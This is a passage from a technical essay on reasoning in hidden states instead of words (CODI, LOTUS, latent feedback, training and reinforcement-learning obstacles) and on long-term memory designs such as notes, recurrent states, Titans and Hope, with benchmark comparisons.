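| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
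| Answer only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |

CODI's deficit grew from 0.7 points with the smallest model to 10.7 with the largest. This is evidence against the simple version of the bandwidth argument, because the larger models evidently didn't fall behind for lack of room. CODI feeds back one hidden state per reasoning step, and a vector of thousands of numbers has ample room for a short calculation such as 17 × 24 = 408.

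LOTUS nearly closed the gap by running the whole model repeatedly over a set of blank positions instead of feeding states back one at a time. It places 150 of these positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, and updates them all at once on each pass. In training, each position has to predict one particular token of the written solution. The model then answers from the hidden states without writing the solution down. At three billion parameters, this reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare calculations, LOTUS scored 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for written reasoning, and its reasoning phase was 6.9 times as fast.

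Much of this success depended on using the written solutions as training targets. Without them, the three-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. The six blocks also fit the test unusually well, since 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps. LOTUS shows that a model can carry out a short, familiar kind of reasoning in hidden states almost as accurately as in words, and faster, but not that hidden states allow better reasoning.

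Other results from the past year support this. The model in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and Grillo, 2026) also refines a set of hidden states in parallel. On HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of short programming tasks, it matched a model trained to reason in writing. *JEPA-Reasoner* (Liu, 2025) separates the network that reasons from the one that writes. With 0.9 billion parameters, its accuracy on GSM8K was 149.5% higher in relative terms than that of an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Relative gains can be large when the baseline is low.

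### Between a word and a hidden state

Some methods pass on more information than a single token but less than a full hidden state. One feeds back a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times that of "multiply". This avoids the information loss that comes from picking one token, but some information is still lost earlier, when the model turns its hidden state into probabilities. According to *SLPO* (2026), the mixture also makes reinforcement learning easier, because standard methods need probabilities over tokens, which the model still produces here but which plain hidden states do not provide.

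Another approach keeps separate tokens but uses new symbols instead of words. In Abstract-CoT (2026), the model reasons in a short sequence of reserved symbols whose meanings it learns in training. It came close to the accuracy of written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026). Sheffield and colleagues count both approaches as departures from reasoning in text.

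Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary token and add the hidden state to it. Their full-bandwidth transformer computes each new input as

input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

Here h is the top hidden state from the previous pass, e is the embedding of the token just written, and W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token thus determines how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the arithmetic in a forward pass.

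Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how much the wider channel helps. They trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. With latent feedback, the models matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. When they also processed the prompt two or three times, they matched models trained on twice as much text in prediction error and on multiple-choice tests. Latent feedback also improved mathematics and coding compared with ordinary decoding from the same weights, and it often shortened the written reasoning. A gain equal to 50% more data is valuable to a developer, but it is much smaller than a thousandfold increase in bandwidth might suggest.

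Because the model still writes a token at every step, its total chain of computation is not longer than before. But the whole chain can now run through hidden states, so the written tokens don't have to contain the intermediate results.

### Absorbing the written steps into the layers

A model can also learn to reason without writing out steps or feeding its internal states back in. In internalised (or implicit) chain of thought, training gradually removes the written steps until the model answers directly. GPT-2 trained this way scored 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with 34.1% for Coconut and 16.5% for a model trained only on answers.

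*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can work on a problem called k-parity. The input is a row of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret set of k of them. Gradient-based training cannot learn this from inputs and answers alone with a reasonable number of examples, because every wrong guess about the secret set scores equally badly. The problem becomes learnable with written steps that multiply the secret numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. For 16 secret numbers, this takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 products on four levels.

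Training in the proof starts with all 15 products visible. It then blanks out one level at a time, and one layer of the network learns to compute each blanked level. Earlier methods removed one step at a time, which takes k − 1 stages instead of log₂ k. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with n, as it does with written reasoning. In an experiment with n = 30 and k = 16, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy without writing any of the steps.

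The proof covers a much simplified transformer. The researchers set by hand which positions each layer works on and which levels each position can attend to, so training had to find only the right pairs of numbers. Parity is also a favourable case because its steps fit into a shallow tree. The Collatz example from the first section needs 111 steps in a row, and internalising cannot fit those into fewer layers unless the network finds a shortcut. Latent feedback adds to a model's serial depth, which internalised reasoning only uses better.

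### BDH-CQ

In August 2026, the AI company Pathway (2026) announced BDH-CQ, a small model with 150 million parameters that solves visual puzzles without written reasoning. It was tested on ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (29.5%), with two attempts allowed per puzzle.

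The model works in two phases, which Engdahl and colleagues describe with two update rules:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

In the first phase, each example D updates a memory S. In the second, the model starts with a workspace H made from the new grid, transforms it repeatedly using the finished memory, and then converts it into an answer. The weights stay fixed throughout. This repetition is closer to looping than to Coconut's feedback from one position to the next. Pathway has kept the exact design secret.

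The result is notable mainly for its low cost, about $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% but cost about 11 times as much, even after an 80% price cut in July. More computation in the workspace raised the score from 21% at low effort to 29.5% at high effort.

But BDH-CQ is a specialist trained on ARC-style puzzles, while Luna is a general-purpose model, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether hidden states are a better medium for reasoning. BDH-CQ's skills were also uneven. In tests the researchers built afterwards, it sorted up to five bars by height almost without error, but with eight bars it got only one of 24 outputs right. Including an example with eight bars raised the score on a matched set from 0 to 13 out of 24.

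The earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a reason for caution about what causes such results. With only 27 million parameters, it attracted wide attention in 2025 for a reported 41% on the same benchmark. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the brain-inspired design that had made HRM famous did not explain its performance. Unlike BDH-CQ, HRM had trained on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles. Two outside researchers reproduced BDH-CQ's score without access to its weights, though both are co-authors of the BDH-CQ paper.

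### The distance to frontier models

The largest model in these comparisons has three billion parameters. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* compares BDH-CQ with Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters. That is 2,700 times as many as BDH-CQ has and 135 times as many as the largest LOTUS model. Engdahl and colleagues mention early experiments with their design at 1 to 600 billion parameters, in which performance improved with size much as it does for transformers, but they give no benchmark scores for those experiments.

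Wang and colleagues also used much less training data. They trained on 400 billion tokens, one seventieth of the 28 trillion used to train Nanbeige4.2-3B, the small looped model from the previous section.

The chains of hidden reasoning are also short. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only around ten latent tokens. In the 100-layer example, that would give a chain of 1,100 layer computations, about 1% of what the same model gets from 1,000 tokens of written reasoning. CODI's growing deficit shows why we can't assume that results at one model size will hold at the next, although LOTUS shows that such a deficit need not be permanent.

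Most of these methods also trained models on written solutions to problems that take a few steps. Frontier models learn much of their long reasoning by trial and error, with a reward based on the final answer. *SLPO* described this kind of training as unexplored for models that feed back plain hidden states as recently as July 2026.

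## Why reasoning without words is hard to train

Transformers train quickly because the text they learn from exists in advance. Hidden states don't exist until the network computes them, which slows down training with latent feedback, lengthens the path gradients travel, and leaves developers with no examples of good hidden reasoning. A model also doesn't assign a probability to every possible vector, as it does with words, and vectors retain small errors that choosing a word would discard.

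### Each step has to wait for the last

Suppose the 100-layer model from earlier sections trains on a text of 1,000 tokens. In ordinary pretraining, layer 1 processes all 1,000 positions at once, then layer 2 does the same, and so on, which makes 100 layer computations in a row. With latent feedback, the input at position 2 includes the top hidden state from position 1, so position 2 can't start until position 1 has gone through all 100 layers. The same text takes 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 layer computations in a row. The total arithmetic barely changes, but 1,000 times as many computations have to happen one after another, and backpropagation has to go back through all of them in sequence.

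Exact latent feedback makes training inefficient because chips have to fetch a layer's weights from memory before using them. If a chip trains on eight 1,000-token texts at once, ordinary training uses each fetched weight for 8,000 positions, while exact latent feedback uses it for only eight before the chip has to fetch it again. According to *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026), the work per fetch then depends directly on how many texts the chip processes at once. This disadvantage disappears when the model generates text, because ordinary models also generate one token at a time.

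Early designs such as the feedback transformer were slow to train. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), most newer designs instead approximate the feedback with a few parallel passes over the whole text. The first pass is an ordinary one. In the second, each position also receives the previous position's top-layer hidden state from the first pass. A third pass uses the states from the second, and so on.

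Three passes take 300 layer computations in a row instead of 100,000, but three times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. They carry feedback across only two tokens, and an exact result for the whole text would take 1,000 passes. But Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states and the prediction error stopped changing after about three passes. They don't know exactly why, but suspect it helps that the written token at each position stays the same from pass to pass.

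They also saved the extra passes for the end of training. In one run, 75% of the batches had one pass, 22% had two and 3% had three, an average of 1.28. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two passes in the last quarter of pretraining. The average score of its largest model, which has four billion parameters, rose from 45.1% to 47.0% on 17 benchmarks.

The remaining extra computation still matters because a developer could use it for something else. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, compared the two uses on models of 60 to 778 million parameters. Latent feedback increased training computation per token by 20–27%. At a compute budget that would take an ordinary model through its data twice, latent feedback needed 8% more computation to reach the same prediction error when data was scarce, but 44–48% less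 when data was plentiful.

Those savings depend on keeping the model's size fixed. Huang and colleagues used their fitted formula to estimate the effect of putting the extra computation into a larger ordinary transformer instead, and the larger transformer performed better in every case. It would cost more to run, so latent feedback remains attractive to a developer who needs a small model.

Parallel passes may also leave a model unable to keep revising a judgement indefinitely, a limit that Mozer and colleagues attribute to parallel training. The quick convergence is consistent with this limit, because three passes could not reproduce the result if the model used the feedback for a chain of 1,000 dependent steps.

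### Gradients through many repeated steps

Backpropagation works backwards through a computation, multiplying the effects of each step, so small differences compound over a long chain. If each step shrinks the training signal, called the gradient, by 1%, only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 of it remains after 1,000 steps, and the early steps get almost no signal. If each step enlarges it by 1%, it grows about 21,000-fold and makes training unstable. These vanishing and exploding gradients held back recurrent networks in the 1990s. Mozer and colleagues note that attention eases the problem because it connects late steps directly to early ones.

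Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of every step, so the software has to keep them in memory. Huginn stores weights for only four looped layers, but its 32 passes through them produce intermediate results for 128 layers.

Truncated backpropagation runs all the steps forward but computes gradients only through the last few. If a 32-pass model computed gradients through only its last eight passes, it would need a quarter of the memory for its loop. The earlier passes get no direct signal about how they affected the result, but they still improve because all passes share the same weights.

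*The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) used truncation to add latent feedback to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an existing model with 4.2 billion parameters. Each token gets a second running vector, which every layer can read and add to and which carries over to the next token. The layers' reading weights start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before and gradually learns to use the feedback. Training makes six parallel passes but computes gradients through only the last two.

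After five billion tokens of further training, the model scored 13 points higher on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, than an ordinary version trained on the same data. It also wrote shorter solutions. Fine-tuning it took about 2.9 times as much computation per token as fine-tuning the ordinary version. But it still scored 3.6 points higher on competition mathematics than an ordinary version that used 1.4 times as much computation overall in fine-tuning. On a broader set of tests, the two scored about the same with equal computation.

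Truncating the gradients took less computation and also worked better. A model trained with gradients through all six passes worked well with exactly six passes and worse with more or fewer. With truncation, the prediction error hardly changed between three and eight passes. This matters because when the model is in use, it computes the feedback exactly, which corresponds to a very large number of passes.

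Of the eight training recipes in the same experiments, the one with the lowest prediction error used two passes, but in actual use it was no more accurate than the ordinary model. Developers normally compare designs by prediction error, so a laboratory could have tried latent feedback, picked the version that had the lowest error and found that it didn't help.

### No hidden states to imitate

A model can first learn written reasoning by imitation. Its pretraining text includes examples of people working through problems, trying an approach and dropping it, so it can produce plausible reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. But nobody has a comparable record of the vectors a network should pass to itself while it solves a problem. Astral Codex Ten gives this as the reason companies don't let a model loop until it has finished, saying that looping would work if they could train the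 model to do it, but that they currently can't.

Most methods for latent reasoning get around this by learning from written solutions. Coconut, for example, replaced the written steps with hidden states in stages. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) tested how well this works as the solutions become more realistic. It compared CODI, which feeds back hidden states, with a new method called C-MTP. C-MTP averages the embeddings of every few tokens in a written solution and trains the model to predict the tokens in the next group. This allows parallel training again, and a training step takes about half as long as with CODI.

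| Accuracy in % (Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters) | Tokens of written reasoning | Written reasoning | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, bare calculations | 27 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K, full sentences | 70 | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| MATH, solutions written by a language model | 350 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

MATH is a set of harder competition problems. Another model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 52.8% on it with written reasoning and at most 14.5% with either latent method. Adding more hidden steps didn't close the gap. CODI scored 12.4% with six steps, 14.5% with ten and 13.0% with 20.

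The simpler tests made latent reasoning look better than it was. More than half of the roughly 385,000 training problems in the GSM8K experiments had one of only 100 structures. CODI solved 13.8% of the four-step problems whose structure was missing from the training data. These were small models working on mathematics, but the results show that success on short, formulaic solutions is weak evidence that a model can reason at length.

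One way around the shortage of data is to have the model keep writing in words, as Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do. The hidden state then only has to help predict the next written token, so any text can serve as training data. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) takes another approach and computes the hidden states from written reasoning during training, instead of having the model generate them one after another. This avoids both the wait for each state and passing gradients back through many steps, but it requires written reasoning for every passage where the model should think.

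Cai and colleagues went further towards silent reasoning by replacing 25% to 90% of each written solution with meaningless filler tokens, which give the model more steps to compute in. The training data did not specify what the carried vector should contain. After training, the model answered 21% of GSM8K problems correctly when it had to respond at once, and 40% after about 1,000 filler tokens. Averaged over several tests, most of the gain came between 64 and 1,024 fillers, far more than the ten or so hidden steps of earlier methods. An ordinary model with the same training gained nothing from the fillers, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers set the carried vector to zero.

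This result is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn to use a long hidden computation without being given hidden states to copy. It also suggests that a model can learn more from six parallel passes than their short reach implies. But the result comes from a single training run, and 40% is a low score for this model, since the ordinary version gets more than 90% of the same problems right when it can write out its reasoning.

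### Rewarding a thought that has no probability

Reinforcement learning works only if a model's attempts at the same problem differ. Written attempts differ because the model samples its words at random. If three out of eight reach the right answer, training can raise the probability of every word in those three. A model that feeds back plain hidden states computes the same vectors each time, so all eight attempts share one line of reasoning and differ at most in how they word the answer. Standard methods also have no probabilities to adjust in that reasoning, because the model doesn't assign them to vectors.

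The obvious remedy is to add random noise to the hidden states. *LEPO* (2026) reports that with this randomness, the model sometimes solved some problems it had almost never solved before, which made them more useful for training. But *Latent-GRPO* (2026) finds that applying GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, directly to hidden-state reasoning is unstable. Random changes can produce vectors unlike any the network has learned to process, and training towards several correct hidden paths at once can do harm.

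The method in You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, called SLPO, supplies a substitute for the missing probability. It gets variation from dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the network's units. At each hidden step, the software runs the network several times with different units switched off and measures how the resulting vectors spread. It then scores the vector that the attempt actually used as if it came from a bell curve:

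score = −‖h − μ‖² / 2σ² − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

Here h is the vector used, μ and σ² are the average and variance of the repeated runs, and d is the number of entries in the vector. Training moves the average towards h if the answer is right and away from h if it is wrong. A second component learns when to stop the hidden steps, so their number no longer has to be fixed.

In every setting tested, SLPO raised the chance that at least one of eight or 16 attempts would succeed, by up to 12 percentage points. Accuracy on a single attempt improved much less. For the stronger of the two one-billion-parameter models, it rose from 54.6% to 55.0% on average across three sets of school mathematics problems. So reinforcement learning on plain hidden states is now possible, but its gains have so far been much smaller than those it brought to written reasoning.

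A rising score doesn't prove that the hidden reasoning improved. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) trained a chess model to use latent thoughts and then applied reinforcement learning. Replacing the thoughts with zeros lowered performance only slightly, and the study found no evidence that the model relied on their content before or after the reinforcement learning.

Keeping the words alongside the hidden states avoids much of the difficulty, because sampling a token still provides both variation and a probability. But the hidden states cause a subtler problem. If the training software approximates them with a few parallel passes, it evaluates a slightly different model from the one that made the attempts. When Cai and colleagues trained a model this way, accuracy fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. They fixed this by saving the carried vectors during each attempt and feeding them back in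 during training. One parallel pass then reproduced the attempt exactly, and training became stable.

The model still led on competition mathematics after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, but its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 4.2. The saved vectors match exactly only if the attempts come from the current weights, so the match is inexact in asynchronous training, where the weights change while attempts are under way.

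### Small errors that words would discard

Sampling a word removes small errors. If a model writes "408", the next pass starts from the same embedding whether the model gave that number a probability of 95% or 97%. A vector fed straight back into the network keeps its small errors. If each step enlarged them by 1%, they would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps, through the same compounding that makes gradients explode. A wrong word is a larger error, but it stays in the text, where the model may detect it.

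Wang and colleagues saw this instability when they trained a model on only one-pass and two-pass batches. It did well at those depths, but its prediction error became unstable when they ran the feedback for longer. Using three passes in 3% of the batches was enough to keep the error flat through 30 feedback steps, and they saw similar stability after 1,000. Cai and colleagues had to rescale the carried vector at every token because the prediction error otherwise grew with each pass.

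Both designs also receive a written token at every step, which helps keep the computation stable. Purely latent chains don't, and *Mull-Tokens* (2025) gave accumulating errors as one reason for avoiding them. In experiments by Yerram and colleagues, C-MTP's calculations were mostly valid at the start of a chain but less often valid towards the end. Its words were suitable, but it dropped signs or got numbers wrong, and later steps built on the mistake. The problem was much smaller on common-sense questions. Long hidden reasoning therefore has to preserve exact values as well as stay stable.

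### Why looping came first

Bounded looping avoids most of these problems because the model still writes a word after every few passes.

| Obstacle | Bounded looping | Feedback alongside words | Long latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel training | unaffected | needs extra passes | needs extra passes, or very slow |
| Gradients | run through two to four passes | truncation works | long chains, few tests |
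| Training data | ordinary text | ordinary text | no hidden states to copy |
| Reinforcement learning | standard methods work | works with saved vectors | needs added noise and a substitute probability |
| Errors | a word follows after a few passes | a word at every step, plus rescaling | can build up over the whole chain |

A looped model can still be trained in parallel, because each pass processes the whole text at once. It also needs no special training data, as Geiping, McLeish and colleagues pointed out for Huginn. The only serious remaining obstacle is handling gradients, which Ouro's developers found easier with fewer passes.

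So it isn't surprising that recurrent depth was the first of these techniques to reach a frontier model, according to the reports about Astra. Each obstacle to feedback alongside words now has at least a partial solution in models of up to about four billion parameters, so that looks like the easier next step, while long reasoning without words is much further away.

### Why laboratories had not adopted neuralese by 2025

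*AI 2027* guessed that the leading companies had left neuralese out of their models because the gain was small compared with the loss of training efficiency. Training with neuralese would prevent parallel prediction, leaving the chips partly idle. *AI 2027* forecast that research would reduce this loss and increase the gain by April 2027.

A sceptic in the online discussion of the forecast found this highly implausible. The sceptic argued that the companies employ creative people who had known about the bottleneck for years, so if models still needed a written chain of thought, it was probably because nobody knew how to do without it. The sceptic thought useful recurrence would take a breakthrough at least as large as the transformer. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that researchers have known about unstable gradients in recurrent networks for 30 years and would probably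 have found any easy solution by now.

The results of 2026 favour *AI 2027*'s explanation in the case of feedback alongside words. A few extra passes late in training removed most of the efficiency loss, and university groups and small industry teams managed this without replacing the transformer. The gains were modest, and a larger ordinary model could often match them with the same training compute. The sceptic has the better case on long silent reasoning. More efficient training would not by itself teach a model what to compute in its hidden states, and the best attempts still perform far worse than written reasoning on realistic problems. Neither side could see what the companies had tried in private.

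The efficiency argument also weakens as companies devote more computation to reinforcement learning. *13 Arguments* estimates that they used to use about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, whereas xAI's Grok 4 seemed to use about equal amounts for each. During reinforcement learning, a model already generates its attempts one token at a time, so latent feedback adds little computation there.

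## Memory that outlasts the context window

Looping and latent feedback let a model compute for longer between written tokens, but neither helps it remember text that has left the context window. Suppose an assistant spends six months working for a magazine editor and has to learn the editor's taste. If they exchange 30,000 tokens of drafts, corrections and comments every working day, the record reaches 3.6 million tokens after 120 working days. A window of one million tokens holds only the last 33 days.

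### Why the window cannot simply grow

A longer window needs a larger KV cache:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

A model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, which stores each number in 2 bytes, uses 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. The first factor of 2 covers keys and values. A million tokens take 328 GB, about four times the memory of an 80 GB Nvidia A100 chip. The editor's full record would take about 1.2 TB, and the provider would need the same amount again for every other user with a similar history.

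Computation grows even faster than the cache because attention compares each token with every earlier one. Reading a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Storing each number in one byte would halve the cache, but the cache would still grow with every token.

A model may also fail to find information that is in its context window. *Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) tested a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on RULER, a benchmark that hides facts in long filler text. When the text contained several similar facts, the model picked the right one 82% of the time at 4,000 tokens and 57% at 32,000. A frontier model's accuracy may fall much less.

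The alternatives all store something smaller than the full cache, and each loses different information.

| Design | What it stores | Writing | Reading | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | keys and values of every token | adds each new token to the list | attention over the whole list | everything outside the window |
| Notes, skill files, retrieval | text outside the model | the model or a person writes it | software copies it into the window | whatever nobody wrote down or the search misses |
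| Recurrent state | a vector or matrix of fixed size | a formula blends in each token | the query multiplies the matrix | details that later tokens blur |
| Neural memory | the weights of a small network | a training step on each batch of tokens | the query runs through the network | associations that later steps weaken |

### Notes, skill files and retrieval

Current products keep long-term memory in text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the main forms. Memory features summarise past conversations in a user profile, which the software inserts at the start of each new conversation. Skill files hold instructions that the model opens only when it needs them. Retrieval searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the window. The magazine's assistant might have a profile that mentions short openings, a skill file on editing interviews, and a searchable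 store of every draft the editor has corrected.

Text takes up little space. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay, predicts that notes will provide most of the benefits of continual learning. It describes a hypothetical task that uses 500,000 tokens of context and leaves 1,000 tokens of memories. At that ratio, six months with the editor would leave 7,200 tokens of notes, and the cache for those notes would take up about 2.4 GB. The editor could also read and correct the notes.

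But good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy doesn't, and guess how that copy will react to the note. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that current models do this poorly. For example, if the editor cuts a joke from an obituary and the model writes the note "no jokes", a fresh copy would wrongly keep jokes out of the next food column.

Retrieval has a similar weakness, since a search for drafts on the same subject can miss a relevant correction to an unrelated article. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) point out that most memory benchmarks test recall of facts, which simple retrieval can often handle. Their benchmark, StructMemEval, tests whether an agent can organise what it stores, for example by keeping a ledger of transactions. An assistant could retrieve any of 300 corrections and still not notice that the editor has become stricter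 about openings since spring.

Developers can also train models to manage their own context. In a method called Context-Folding, an agent branches off to do a subtask and keeps only a summary of the result. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the agent then needs only a tenth as much active context.

### Fixed-size recurrent states

Mamba and similar models keep a recurrent state of constant size instead of a KV cache. In the simplest version, called linear attention, the state is a matrix M:

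Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ, output = qₜMₜ

Each token adds the product of its key and value to the matrix, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves something close to the value. If the 80-layer model kept one 128 × 128 matrix per key-value head, its memory would take 21 MB however long the text became, which is as much as the KV cache takes for 64 tokens.

Because all associations share one matrix, they interfere with each other. If the editor wants "per cent" in January and "%" from June, the matrix returns a blend of the two. Mamba2 reduces this by shrinking the old contents before it adds new ones. DeltaNet subtracts the value the matrix currently returns for a key before it adds the new value, so "%" replaces "per cent". Gated DeltaNet does both.

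Models such as Mamba still struggle with long texts. Later tokens should be easier to predict, because the model has more text to go on. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a transformer's predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, while those of the original Mamba stopped after 16,000.

### Memory that trains itself

Sun and colleagues proposed using a small machine learning model as the recurrent state. They pointed out that training already compresses a huge body of text into a network's weights, so training on the current text might compress that too. Their test-time training (TTT) layers update the small model's weights W while the large model runs:

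Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ), where ℓ = ‖f(kₜ; W) − vₜ‖²

Here xₜ is the token's hidden state, from which the layer computes the key kₜ and value vₜ. The function f is the small model, ℓ measures how badly f predicts the value from the key, and θ is the step size. Each update moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. To read the memory, the layer runs a query through f with the updated weights.

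Suppose the memory is a single number W that starts at 0, and the key for "opening anecdote" and the value for "cut it" are both 1. The error is (0 − 1)² = 1 and its gradient is −2, so a step size of 0.1 raises W to 0.2. When the editor cuts a second anecdote, the gradient is −1.6 and W rises to 0.36. Each repetition changes the memory less because the memory predicts the value better.

During ordinary training, the rest of the network learns which keys and values are worth storing. Once the model is in use, only W changes. As with latent feedback, no step can start until the previous one finishes, so Sun and colleagues save time by computing the gradients for 16 tokens at once from the same starting weights.

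Models with test-time training (TTT) layers, ranging from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, kept improving their predictions as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, as the transformer did. The version that used a two-layer network as its memory looked the most promising on long texts, but moving its weights in and out of the chip's memory took a lot of time.

### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum and forgetting to this kind of update. The three Google researchers use the same error ℓ, but the memory M now changes in two steps:

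Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

They call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicts a value badly. The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ carries part of the previous update forward. If the editor unexpectedly calls an opening dishonest and then explains why in three ordinary sentences, the carried-over surprise helps the memory store the explanation too. αₜ controls forgetting, from 0 (keep everything) to 1 (erase everything). The model computes α, η and θ separately for each token.

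In the variant that did best on long texts, the software splits the text into segments. For each segment, it queries the memory and adds the results to the front as extra tokens. Attention then processes the segment and these tokens together, and its output updates the memory.

Behrouz and colleagues hid a number in filler text and tested whether small models could find it.

| Accuracy in % by length of text | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
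|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 14.2 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 47.2 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| TTT | 60.2 | 36.6 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Titans memory without attention | 100.0 | 99.8 | 93.4 | 80.2 |
| Titans memory with attention | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 97.4 |

All the models had trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary transformer, so it shows only that Titans beats other compressed memories. On a harder long-context test, the memory without attention was 92.7% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 85.6% without the forgetting term, and to 85.3% with a plain matrix in place of its network.

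The largest Titans model, with 760 million parameters, averaged 52.5% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer. *Titans* also reports that the design scales to more than two million tokens. A reimplementation, *Titans Revisited* (2025), confirmed that the memory recovers some of the information lost by splitting the text. But updating the memory did not produce meaningful learning when the rest of the network stayed frozen.

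### Hope

A transformer's attention adapts to every new token, while its feed-forward weights never change in use. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, introduced a model called Hope with parts that change at speeds in between. It replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks, for example y = B₃(B₂(B₁(x))), and updates block i only once every Cᵢ tokens:

new weights = old weights − Σ ηₜ∇L(old weights; xₜ), summed over the last Cᵢ tokens

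L is the model's training error, usually for predicting the next token. Suppose the three blocks update every 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens. At 30,000 tokens a day, the first would update 60 times a day, the second six times and the third about every other day. The fastest block could adapt to the current article, and the slowest to preferences that recur across many articles. If the fastest block loses something useful, a slower one may still hold it. Hope also replaces attention with a Titans-style memory that adjusts its own keys, values and step sizes as it runs.

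With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, ahead of Titans at 56.8% and a transformer at 53.4%. It did much worse than the transformer at exact recall. When a text of 16,000 tokens contained several similar facts, the transformer found the right one 61.4% of the time, Hope 14.8% and Titans 8.2%. A variant that kept ordinary attention and added only the multi-speed blocks scored 60.8%, so the blocks did not improve recall on this test.

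Behrouz and colleagues also report that Hope still performed well on texts of ten million tokens in BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through a long document. They had fine-tuned Hope for the task, and they note that small models can do far worse without this step. The large models in the comparison, such as GPT-4, were not fine-tuned for the task and failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The result shows that a fixed-size memory can pick out a few relevant facts from a very long text if it has learned what to look for, but an assistant doesn't know in advance which of the editor's remarks will matter in five months.

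### Fitting a memory to an existing model

*Titan-Llama*, from October 2026, adds Titans-style memory to an already trained model, so a developer doesn't have to train a new one. Pan and Behrouz restricted attention in the first four layers of the one-billion-parameter Llama to segments of 512 tokens and gave those layers neural memories for everything earlier. They froze Llama's weights and trained only the added parts, which make up about 1% of the total. This partly answers *Titans Revisited*, because the frozen network could use the memory once the added parts were trained to work with it.

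| Accuracy in % | Full attention | Segments only | Segments plus memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.3 | 23.9 | 40.5 |
| LongHealth (questions on patient records) | 54.3 | 14.5 | 40.8 |
| One hidden fact, 32,000 tokens | 99.3 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
| Several questions at once, 32,000 tokens | 83.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 |

The memory recovered most of the loss on QuALITY, but its training included questions from that benchmark, so LongHealth is the better test. At shorter lengths, the model sometimes beat full attention. For example, it scored 91.3% at picking out one of several similar facts in 4,000 tokens, while full attention scored 82.0%.

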